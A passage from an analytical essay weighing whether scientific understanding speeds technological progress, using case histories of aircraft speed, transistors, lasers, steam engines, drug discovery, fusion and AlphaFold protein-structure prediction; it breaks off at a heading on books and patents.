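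The last increase came in July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the flight was timed for the country's bicentennial, and the crew had flown the same course at the same speed the day before, but cloud prevented observers from confirming the altitude. The SR-71 first flew in 1964, so engineers had already reached this level in the 1960s.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on AI forecasting, attributes the rise in the air speed record to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The essay says the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because the last type had reached its limit and no government or company wanted to pay for another. Lack of demand seems the more important reason, because much faster aircraft have flown. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane,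 reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached about 10,870 km/h in 2004.

Aerodynamic theory continued to improve after 1976, and engineers can now calculate on a computer flows that earlier designers could only measure. They have used this knowledge mostly to reduce fuel use, because that is what airlines pay for. If q were the distance an aircraft can carry each passenger on a litre of fuel, it would have kept rising long after 1976. But the record for speed, the kind of performance that had made aircraft famous, stood still while engineers' understanding improved.

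### Solid-state theory and the first transistor

The theory behind the transistor came well before the device. In 1928 Felix Bloch used quantum mechanics to describe how electrons move through a crystal, and in 1931 Alan Wilson explained why some crystals conduct electricity, others do not, and semiconductors fall in between. Electrons in a crystal can have only energies within certain ranges. In a semiconductor, a small gap separates a range that is full of electrons from one that is nearly empty. Adding traces of another element either supplies extra electrons or leaves holes where electrons are missing, and this controls how well the crystal conducts.

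Researchers at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, used this theory to look for a solid replacement for the vacuum tube after the Second World War, but it did not lead them straight to one. In 1945 William Shockley calculated that an electric field should change the current through a thin layer of semiconductor enough to amplify a signal, but experiments showed almost no effect. John Bardeen suggested in 1946 that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material inside from the field. He and Walter Brattain were investigating this when they made the first transistor in December 1947.

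The inventors of the first transistor were unsure at first how the current flowed through it. Within weeks Shockley worked out the theory of a better design, the junction transistor, but Bell Labs needed about three years to make one that worked well, because the design required very pure and regular crystals. The theory helped researchers choose what to build and explain a failure. Progress also depended on methods for purifying germanium and silicon, which had advanced during the war because radar receivers needed them.

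Computer hardware did not obviously begin to improve faster when transistors arrived. Rick Korzekwa, a physicist at AI Impacts, cites this in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) as a counterexample to his view that progress tends to speed up after a major invention. He notes that Moore's law and related trends stayed remarkably smooth through large changes in the underlying technology. Of the three inventions, the transistor perhaps had the best theory behind it, yet it shows the least visible change of pace.

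### Rules for making transistors smaller

In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce separately found ways to put several components on one piece of semiconductor. After that, manufacturers could improve these integrated circuits mainly by shrinking the components. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for predicting the effects of this shrinking.

Suppose that engineers divide all the dimensions of a transistor, and the voltage across it, by the same number κ (kappa), and adjust the added impurities to match. The electric field inside stays the same, because the voltage and the distance have fallen together. The rules then predict that:

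- κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area;
- each one switches κ times as fast;
- each one uses 1/κ² as much power.

For example, if κ is 1.4, a chip can hold twice as many transistors, each working 1.4 times as fast and using half the power. The chip can then do about 2.8 times as much work per second without producing more heat. This gain is κ³, the same third power that gave chips a high value of A in Basnet and Magee's model.

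The rules were unusually useful because a chip designer in 1974 could use them to predict that a smaller transistor would also be faster and use less power. The designer could therefore expect it to be better in nearly every way, provided that the factory could make it.

Dennard's rules cannot have started the trend. Gordon Moore published his first forecast in 1965, nine years before Dennard's paper, and expected the number of components on a chip to double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. If the rules had raised k, the curve should have become steeper after 1974, and it did not. The rules may have kept it from flattening, but the curve alone cannot show this.

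Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. Physicists understood this leakage well, but their understanding did not remove it. Processor clock speeds then almost stopped rising while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so whether progress stayed on trend depends on which quantity is q.

Moore's law was also steady for a reason outside physics. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need and when, so companies that made materials, machines and designs could plan for the same date. A trend is easier to forecast when thousands of firms are trying to follow it, however well people understand the technology.

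### The rising cost of a steady trend

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured how much research it took to keep the trend going in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated the improvement rate as the product of two things:

improvement rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers working on chips by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, while chip density had kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to about one eighteenth of its former level, a decline of nearly 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

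A constant k can therefore hide growing difficulty. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each only as productive as a researcher in 2014, the industry would have doubled chip density about every 36 years instead of every two. Density stayed on a straight line on a logarithmic graph because companies kept hiring researchers, so a forecaster who looked only at density might wrongly conclude that progress came easily.

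Bloom and colleagues measure improvement in percentages, which is the right measure for extrapolating Moore's law because anyone who does so is forecasting a percentage. Their result depends on that choice. Counted in transistors, each researcher now adds many more than before, because doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds far more than doubling one with a few thousand.

Engineers knew much more about transistors in 2014 than in 1971, yet the same amount of research produced much less improvement. This is strong evidence against attributing the whole trend to understanding. It does not show that understanding was unhelpful, because each step may have become harder for physical reasons, and research productivity might have fallen even faster if engineers had known less.

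### Why the laser took so long

A laser works by putting more atoms into a high-energy state than a lower one. Light passing through the material then makes the high-energy atoms release more light of the same kind, faster than the others absorb it. Albert Einstein described the basic process, stimulated emission, in 1917. Charles Townes, one of the physicists who developed the idea of the laser, thought that at least some people understood all the necessary physics by about 1930. In his essay *The first laser*, Townes asks why nobody built one then.

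Understanding the physics behind the laser was evidently not enough to make anyone use that physics for thirty years, partly because few people wanted a laser. When the first one appeared in 1960, people called it "a solution looking for a problem".

The work that led to the laser began with the maser, a similar device for microwaves, which Townes and his colleagues first operated in 1954. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) reports that physicists expected a version for visible light to be much harder to build, for two reasons. Atoms lose their extra energy spontaneously more readily at higher frequencies, so the device might need too much power. A maser's chamber was also about as wide as one wavelength, which would be impossibly small for light.

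In 1957 Townes worked through the equations and found that visible light would need no more excited atoms than microwaves did. Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs dealt with the size of the chamber by proposing a long one with mirrors at the ends and transparent sides, so that only light travelling along its length would build up. They published both ideas in December 1958, with a calculation showing that a laser filled with potassium vapour would need a practical amount of power.

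Other physicists had thought of parts of this, but Bromberg finds that the paper was very influential because it brought the ideas together and supported them with calculations. It prompted new work at IBM and elsewhere, and the first laser operated 17 months after the paper appeared. This is good evidence that theory can speed up a search, although a well-funded race was also under way.

### Disagreement about ruby

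Researchers could not tell from the theory which material to use. Townes's students at Columbia University worked with potassium vapour, which darkened the glass and damaged the seals. At Bell Labs, Ali Javan chose a mixture of helium and neon. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories chose a solid, pink ruby, because solids could give more power in a smaller, tougher device.

Schawlow had said publicly that pink ruby would not work, because its laser light would come from atoms dropping to their lowest energy state and it would be very hard to move enough atoms out of that state first. Another physicist, Irwin Wieder, had estimated that only about 1% of the light ruby absorbed was useful for producing laser light. Maiman doubted that figure, measured a much higher efficiency himself, and decided that a bright flash lamp might be enough. His supervisor also doubted the material, but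 Maiman's ruby laser worked on 16 May 1960.

The competitors all accepted the same theory of stimulated emission. Maiman succeeded because he had a better measurement of one crystal, a workable material that Wieder's figure had made look hopeless. The Wrights had similarly succeeded after correcting Smeaton's old figure, which had made their glider look better than it was.

Two projects at Bell Labs allow a rough comparison of theory with trial and error. John Sanders, who was visiting for less than a year, tried to make a laser with pure helium by experiment alone and failed. Javan first studied how energy passed between helium and neon atoms, so that he could choose the best conditions in advance. His laser worked in December 1960, though only after several mirror arrangements had failed. The comparison favours Javan's method, but he also had more than twice as long as Sanders, a large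 budget and expert colleagues.

Research money was unusually easy to get. American military spending on research rose sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, its first satellite, in October 1957. A small company called TRG asked a new defence agency for $300,000 to work on lasers and received $999,000. The number of industrial laboratories in the United States also grew, from about 3,000 in 1950 to more than 5,400 in 1960. By the end of 1960, researchers had built five kinds of laser.

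### How fast light became more intense

Of the three technologies, the laser shows the largest change in rate. Korzekwa estimates that the highest available intensity of artificial light, measured as power per unit area, doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after 1960. This is a rise in k from about 0.07 to 1.4.

The exact figures are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*, which gives the data behind the estimate, puts the doubling time for the first fifteen years at four months. Doubling every four months for fifteen years multiplies intensity by about 35 trillion, compared with about a billion for doubling every six months. AI Impacts also reports average growth of 190% a year from 1943 to 2008, which would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰ and so contradicts its statement that modern lasers are about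 10¹⁶ times as intense as the best source of 1943. Korzekwa estimated many of the values himself, and no other researcher checked them.

The acceleration also began before the laser. In 1943 scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 degrees, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for earlier lamps. AI Impacts estimates that this "argon flash" represented about 1,000 years of progress at the previous rate. It used no new physics, but nobody had previously needed a flash bright enough to justify destroying the lamp.

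Earlier inventors had seldom tried to increase peak intensity, which partly explains its slow growth before 1943. The measure also favours lasers. Power is energy divided by time, so the same energy gives a more powerful flash when it is released in less time. One joule of light released over a thousandth of a second has a power of 1,000 watts, but over ten billionths of a second it has a power of 100 million watts. Soon after the first laser, engineers at Hughes learned to shorten the pulses, which raised intensity enormously even where the total amount of light did not increase.

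Lasers have a physical advantage over hot objects, which can shine more intensely only by becoming hotter. A laser organises its light so that engineers can concentrate it without heating the source as much. Understanding this difference let them exceed a limit that had held for centuries. The rapid growth that followed seems to have come partly from that knowledge and partly from many people starting to improve a new device at once.

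The laser's progress was also hard to predict, even though its theory had been thoroughly tested. AI Impacts gives an average doubling time of one year for intensity over roughly the laser's first five decades, or about 50 doublings. If 45 of them came in the first fifteen years, the other five took about 35 years. Extending the early trend from 1975 to 2010 would have overestimated intensity by a factor of about 10³⁰. With Korzekwa's slower early rate, the overestimate would be a factor of about 10¹⁵.

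### What three successes can establish

These histories make the mechanism behind the weak form of the claim plausible. Whitcomb's work on drag, the theory of semiconductors, and Townes and Schawlow's calculation each gave people a reason to try designs they might otherwise have ignored or abandoned. In each case we can trace the steps from the knowledge to a working device.

We cannot tell how much of k came from understanding, because engines, materials, military budgets and the number of researchers changed over the same years. We have no comparison case in which those changes happened without the theory.

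The way people choose such examples makes the problem worse. Korzekwa's technologies were first suggested by the public as cases of sudden progress, and his group then favoured those with clear measures of performance. He gives about a 50% chance that at least one of his general patterns is mostly wrong. Suppose that a hundred fields acquired a sound theory and ten of them then improved much faster. Someone who studied only those ten would see theory followed by rapid progress every time, even if the theory had made no difference. To measure its effect, researchers would also need to study the other ninety and the fields that sped up without a theory.

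## Case histories of steam engines, drugs, fusion and protein structure

Steam engines and protein structure prediction both improved greatly before anyone had a theory of the central process. In drug discovery and fusion, scientists learned a great deal, yet new drugs became more expensive to find and nobody has built a fusion power station.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam pumping engine in 1712, to drain mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the vacuum. Engineers rated these engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel (84 pounds) of coal. A bushel of good coal contains enough heat to raise roughly 900 million pounds one foot, so dividing an engine's duty by 900 million gives its approximate efficiency.

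| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 Newcomen engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 1% |
| James Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 2% |
| Watt's later engines (disputed) | 26 | 3% |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1821 | 28 | 3% |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 | 6% |
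| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | 11% |

The Newcastle average is from William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844), and the other figures are from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001). The figure of 26 million for Watt may be too high. Grace's Guide quotes an early historian of the engines who wrote that Watt had calculated it, but the historian could find no record of an engine achieving it.

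Smeaton, the engineer whose coefficient later misled the Wright brothers, made his gain by trial and error. He built a small model of a Newcomen engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best combination. Watt saved much more coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the main cylinder hot. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the first Cornish engine, which combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam. Engineers then raised the pressure further and shut off the steam earlier in each stroke, letting it expand to push the piston the rest of the way. They also enlarged the boilers and kept heat from escaping. Pole found these changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made which.

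The science that explains these gains came late. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the most work an engine can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates, but few people read him. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) put the theory into its modern form in about 1850. In that form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the steam)

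with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 16%. Steam at 140 °C, which requires a higher pressure, raises it to 24%. Cornish engineers had been exploiting this difference for decades before anyone could calculate it.

Efficiency had therefore risen about 18-fold, from 0.6% to 11%, before the theory of thermodynamics was complete. The best modern steam power stations turn about 45% of their fuel's heat into electricity, a further fourfold gain. Measured in doublings, about two thirds of the total improvement came before the theory was complete.

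The steam engine is strong evidence that a technology can improve for a long time before anyone explains it, but it improved slowly, so it is a poor example of fast progress without understanding. Average duty rose about ninefold between 1769 and the early 1840s, which gives a k of about 0.03 and a doubling time of 23 years. The comparison is rough because the engines stood in different districts and burned different coal.

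### How Cornish engineers learned from one another

Watt's patent gave him and his partner, Matthew Boulton, control over improvements to the engine until 1800. They refused to license it to rival engineers, including Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed an engine that used steam in two cylinders in turn. When the patent expired, Cornish mine owners stopped ordering from the partners. The owners also neglected their engines for about ten years because they no longer had to pay Watt's fees.

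In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design, operating methods and duty of each engine in the district. The first reporter, Joel Lean, took the number of strokes from a counter in a locked box, so an engineer could not easily exaggerate it. Anyone planning a new engine could see which designs were doing best and start from those.

Nuvolari explains why rivals shared this information. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a high published duty helped an engineer get the next one. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 steam engine patents that Britain granted between 1750 and 1852.

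Nuvolari concludes that sharing information greatly accelerated progress. The decade before 1811 supports him, because progress was slow when engineers had much the same scientific knowledge but no reports. However, two other changes may also have sped up progress. Trevithick introduced his high-pressure engine at almost the same time as the reports began, and mines were buying many new engines because copper mining was expanding. The reports probably helped engineers get more out of Trevithick's design, which would fit Nelson's view that good tests can substitute for theory.

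The average duty of Cornish steam engines (the work they did per bushel of coal) rose before physicists had worked out the theory of heat engines. After the 1850s, when the theory had just been developed, duty slowly fell as copper mining declined and the mines stopped investing in new engines.

### What earlier science contributed

One reply is that the steam engine did depend on science, though on older science than thermodynamics. Evangelista Torricelli showed in the 1640s that air has weight and exerts pressure, and Otto von Guericke used this pressure to do work. In 1690 Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam left a vacuum and the atmosphere pushed a piston down, the same effect that Newcomen's engine relied on. With a perfect vacuum under a piston 21 inches across, the atmosphere would push down with about 5,000 pounds of force.

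Historians do not know how much of this Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read. The case is clearer for Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow and discussed heat with the chemist Joseph Black. Black had found that boiling water absorbs a large amount of heat without getting hotter. Turning water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as warming it from freezing to boiling, so an engine that wastes steam also wastes a lot of coal. Watt later denied that Black's theory had led him to the separate condenser, but he had made careful measurements of his own.

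Engine builders thus knew why the piston moved and where much of the heat went, but not how heat becomes work or how much work they could hope to get. Mokyr would count their measurements and rules as part of the engine's epistemic base, but the explanation of why the engine worked remained partial until after most of the gains had been made.

### More biology and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug discovery appears to show the opposite failure, understanding without progress. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

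Biology advanced enormously over the same years. Sequencing the first human genome took more than ten years and cost about $3 billion, but by the mid-2010s sequencing a genome took a few days and cost about $1,000, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*. Chemists could also make and test far more compounds. Scannell and colleagues noted that working out a protein's structure with X-rays took at least a thousand times less labour than in the 1960s.

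*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development* points out that the number of new drugs each year stayed roughly level from the 1950s to the 2010s, so the fall in new drugs per dollar of research reflects rising costs. Medicine did not get worse, since doctors could still prescribe the older drugs. Research on computer chips became less productive at a similar pace, but chip companies kept chips improving rapidly by doing more research. Drug companies also did more research, but the number of new drugs stayed about the same.

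Estimates of cost are also uncertain. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites one study that put the average cost of a new drug at about $1.3 billion, using public data mostly from smaller companies, and another that put it at about $2.8 billion, using confidential data from ten large ones. An error of that size would be small compared with an 80-fold fall, but it could hide a modest change over a few years.

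### Why drug research became less productive

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. The first is that a new drug has to compete with cheap older ones. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would be hard to sell if each had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were free. The second cause is that regulators have demanded more evidence of safety and benefit, often after a disaster such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. The third is that companies competing for a valuable market added staff and projects without enough regard for the return.

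The fourth cause is the most relevant to the claim about understanding. Researchers used to test relatively few compounds, often in live animals, and look for a useful effect. Later they chose a molecule thought to cause a disease and screened huge numbers of compounds against it. Scannell and colleagues suspected that the industry had overestimated how much the new method would improve a drug's chance of success in patients.

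Scannell and Jim Bosley developed this idea in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They focused on predictive validity, the correlation between how well a compound does in a laboratory test and how well it works in people. A simplified version of their argument assumes that both results follow bell curves and that a company picks the compound with the best test score. The expected benefit of that compound is then

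benefit = r × m

where r is the correlation and m is the expected top score, both score and benefit being in standard deviations above the average. The top score among 1,000 compounds is about 3.24, and among 10,000 it is about 3.85. If r is 0.5, testing ten times as many compounds therefore raises the benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 while still testing only 1,000 compounds gives 1.94, so a slightly better test is worth as much as ten times more testing.

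Good tests may also fall out of use because they succeed. Tests on bacteria in a laboratory dish or a mouse predict fairly well what an antibiotic will do in a patient, so researchers found effective antibiotics and had less reason to keep looking. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal tests are poor guides. On this explanation, progress was limited by knowledge of which compounds would help patients, which grew more slowly than knowledge of molecules. The explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can measure r for most tests until many drugs have been through clinical trials.

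Another common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. *When Quality Beats Quantity* argues that this explanation risks being circular if its only evidence is that companies now find fewer drugs per dollar.

The decline in approvals per dollar since 1950 seems to have stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had risen since then. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Part of the rise came from drugs for rare diseases, which often need smaller trials, so it does not prove that science had made research more productive. Most candidates still fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, puts the approval rate for drugs entering human trials at about 10%.

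Genetics gives better evidence that understanding helps. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) compared drug projects with and without support from human genetics. A project had this support if people with variants of the relevant gene had different rates of the disease. Projects with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to progress from first human trials to approval. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is within one industry and one period, so it comes closer to testing the weak form than the long-run trend does.

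### Other routes to better medicine

Counting new drugs leaves out surgery and medical devices. Nelson (2007) argues in *How Medical Know-how Progresses* that medicine progresses through biological research, new tools and treatments, and what doctors learn in practice, and that each can advance without the others. Cataract treatment improved greatly over thirty years because surgeons learned to replace a cloudy lens with a plastic one, and hardly any of the improvements depended on knowing more about how the eye works. Similarly, engineers improved stents, which hold clogged arteries open, without learning much more about why arteries clog.

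Nelson's example of the opposite is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. In 2007 scientists knew which genetic defect caused it but had no cure, and doctors had found the most effective treatments through practical experience. The example is weaker now, because American regulators approved the first drug that acts on the faulty protein in 2012 and a drug combination that helps most patients in 2019. The first drug still came 23 years after researchers identified the gene in 1989, though this delay was shorter than the one for steel.

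Learning in practice also has drawbacks that off-line research avoids. Doctors cannot experiment freely on patients, and they may wait years to see whether a treatment has worked. Nelson points out that by then they may have changed the treatment, so the trial result applies to an earlier version. This is one reason medicine cannot simply copy the Cornish engineers, who could compare duty every month.

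### Fusion and the triple product

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists had worked out by the end of the 1930s that it powers the stars. The easiest fuel to use on Earth is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel one another, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At such temperatures it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons.

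In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions that a useful fusion reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain his reasoning and its later extensions. These conditions depend on the density of the nuclei (n), their temperature (T) and the energy confinement time (τ), which is the energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which energy leaks out.

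Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which can stay and heat the plasma. If half the nuclei are deuterium and half tritium, the heating per cubic metre is (n²/4) × R × E. Here R is a reaction rate that depends on temperature, and E is the energy of one alpha particle. The plasma holds energy of 3nT per cubic metre and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Ignoring losses by radiation, it can keep itself hot if

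n × T × τ ≥ 12 × T² / (R × E)

Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million °C. Between about 10 and 20 keV, R rises roughly in proportion to T², so the right-hand side hardly changes. The product of density, temperature and confinement time, called the triple product, must then exceed about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

The most successful magnetic fusion machine has been the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber developed in the Soviet Union. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles these results, except for JET's triple product, which follows from its other three values.

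| Tokamak | Year | Temperature (keV) | Nuclei per m³ | Confinement time (s) | Triple product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT | 1976 | 1.5 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1997 | 28 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.51 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |

The record rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, which gives a k of 0.41 and a doubling time of 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. No tokamak in the compilation has beaten the 1995 result, so extending the trend to 2025 would have overestimated the record by a factor of about 200,000.

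The triple product is an imperfect measure of progress. Researchers can trade density against confinement time without changing the ratio of fusion power to heating power, but they cannot trade either against temperature. TFTR's record plasma was much hotter than is best for producing power, and it released only 16% as much fusion power as the machine used to heat it. JET reached 63% two years later, despite a lower triple product.

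Cost and size explain much of the stall. Larger plasmas hold their heat for longer, so the next big advance in a conventional tokamak required a much larger machine. Governments agreed in 2006 to build one, ITER, in France, but it has had long delays. Wurzel and Hsu list 2039 as the date for its key results, and 2027 for those of SPARC, a smaller private machine with stronger magnets.

### Whether anyone understood the plasma

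The difficulty in fusion was confining the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu say that trying to do this drove the development of plasma physics as a discipline, so researchers were creating much of the necessary science while they built the machines. Fusion therefore looks like a well-understood technology that failed to progress only if we count just the physics of the reaction between nuclei.

Early theory badly underestimated how quickly heat would escape from a fusion plasma, because it left out turbulence, the small swirling motions that carry heat to the edge. One of the most useful discoveries came by accident in 1982, when researchers at the German tokamak ASDEX found that the plasma suddenly held its energy about twice as long above a certain heating power. No theory had predicted this. ITER's designers estimated how long its plasma would hold energy mainly from a formula fitted to results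 from earlier tokamaks, which let them predict performance without fully explaining it.

Physicists' understanding of fusion still has gaps. For decades they did not know how alpha particles would affect the turbulence in a reactor. Camp (2026), in *The power plant players unlocking the grid*, reports simulations suggesting that the particles help keep heat in. Experiments in a plasma that heats itself will have to confirm this.

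Theory has nevertheless become good enough to guide design. Wendelstein 7-X, in Germany, is a stellarator, which uses twisted magnets in place of the large current that flows through a tokamak's plasma. Its designers used computers to calculate magnet shapes that would reduce the loss of heat and particles. In May 2025 it set a record triple product for long plasmas and sustained it for 43 seconds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research*. World Nuclear News' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new fusion performance records* reports that tokamaks still hold the record for short plasmas.

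Other machines also made progress in 2026. In August the British tokamak MAST Upgrade finished a round of experiments in which it reached its highest plasma pressure yet, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026). MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that in October the Canadian company General Fusion announced it had heated a plasma past 1 keV. General Fusion's method is different from a tokamak's, but PLT had passed that temperature fifty years earlier.

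### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. Researchers hoped that by 2012 they would get more energy out than the lasers put in. Their simulations were too optimistic, and they did not succeed until December 2022.

| Date | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Energy out ÷ laser energy in |
|---|---|---|
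| September 2013 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Progress was highly uneven because a small improvement in the capsule can cause a large jump in energy. Once alpha particles heat the fuel faster than it cools, more fuel burns and produces more alpha particles. The April 2025 test repeated a design that had produced 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, attributes the better result to a higher-quality target and better delivery of the laser energy. A forecaster who knew the physics of ignition still could not have predicted this result closely, because it was so sensitive to small defects.

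The record had not changed by early 2026. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reported that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. NIF's ratio leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers, which is more than a hundred times the energy they deliver. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser power station would probably need a ratio of at least 100.

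Fusion counts against the strong form of the claim. The triple product rose fastest while plasma theory was immature and stalled while the theory improved. Other engineering problems complicate the case, because engineers also have to breed tritium, protect the walls from neutrons and make the plant affordable, and a better theory of plasma wouldn't solve those problems.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

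A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it usually has to fold into a particular shape to do its job. Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed around 1960 that some proteins, once unfolded, could refold by themselves, which implied that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. For decades afterwards, researchers tried to calculate the shape from the sequence. Experiments could also determine the shape, but finding it for a single protein might take months or years.

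Since 1994 an international contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting protein structure every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The usual score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids a prediction puts close to their true positions. A prediction that scores about 90 is comparable in accuracy to a structure found by experiment.

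The best team's typical score on the hardest targets was around 40 or lower in each contest from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60. A redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest targets in 2020 and 92 across all targets. Extending the 2006–2016 trend would have given a forecast of about 40 for 2020. The jump was fast and very hard to predict from past scores.

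AlphaFold depended on a lot of earlier knowledge. Related species often have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one may survive in evolution only when the other changes to fit, so positions that change together are likely to be close together. The 2018 system used these patterns to predict the distances between amino acids, then searched for a shape that matched them. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the shape more directly. Both systems learned from a public archive that experimenters had built up since 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by 2020.

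### Why accurate prediction is not a theory of folding

Researchers who study folding want to know which forces hold a protein's final shape together and how the chain finds that shape so quickly. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein trying every possible arrangement at random would need longer than the age of the universe to fold, while real proteins often fold in less than a second. AlphaFold gives the final arrangement of the atoms, but not the steps by which the protein reached it or how long they took.

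AlphaFold can also give the right answer for reasons that have little to do with the forces involved. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. On the computer, they removed the features of a protein that let a small molecule attach to it. AlphaFold 3 often still placed the molecule in the same spot, although there was little physical reason for it to stay there. This suggests that AlphaFold 3 relied partly on similar proteins in its training data.

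However, there is some evidence that AlphaFold 2 contains information about why proteins take the shapes they do. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate shapes for a protein without the evolutionary data it normally uses, and found that it could distinguish accurate shapes from inaccurate ones very well. They argued that it had learned an approximation to the physical energy of a protein. If they are right, researchers would still have to extract that information in a form that people could use to explain folding.

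By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and most of the leading teams in that year's CASP had built on AlphaFold 2. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for the work. In the 2024 CASP, predictions for single proteins were mostly very accurate, but RNA structures and how strongly drugs bind to proteins remained difficult to predict.

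Biologists can now use a predicted shape to plan experiments without knowing how the protein folded, much as Cornish engineers could use a table of duty. Cheaper structures may help drug companies too. But drug approvals per dollar fell for decades even as protein structures became far easier to obtain, because researchers can learn from a structure what a drug might bind to, but much less about whether the drug will help a patient.

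## Statistical tests of whether science speeds up technology

A few famous inventions cannot show how much science usually helps, so economists and engineers have compared thousands of inventions, or dozens of whole technologies. Their results seem to conflict. Inventions that draw on science tend to have more influence on later inventions, but technologies whose inventors cite more science do not clearly improve faster.

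### English books and patents, 1600–1800

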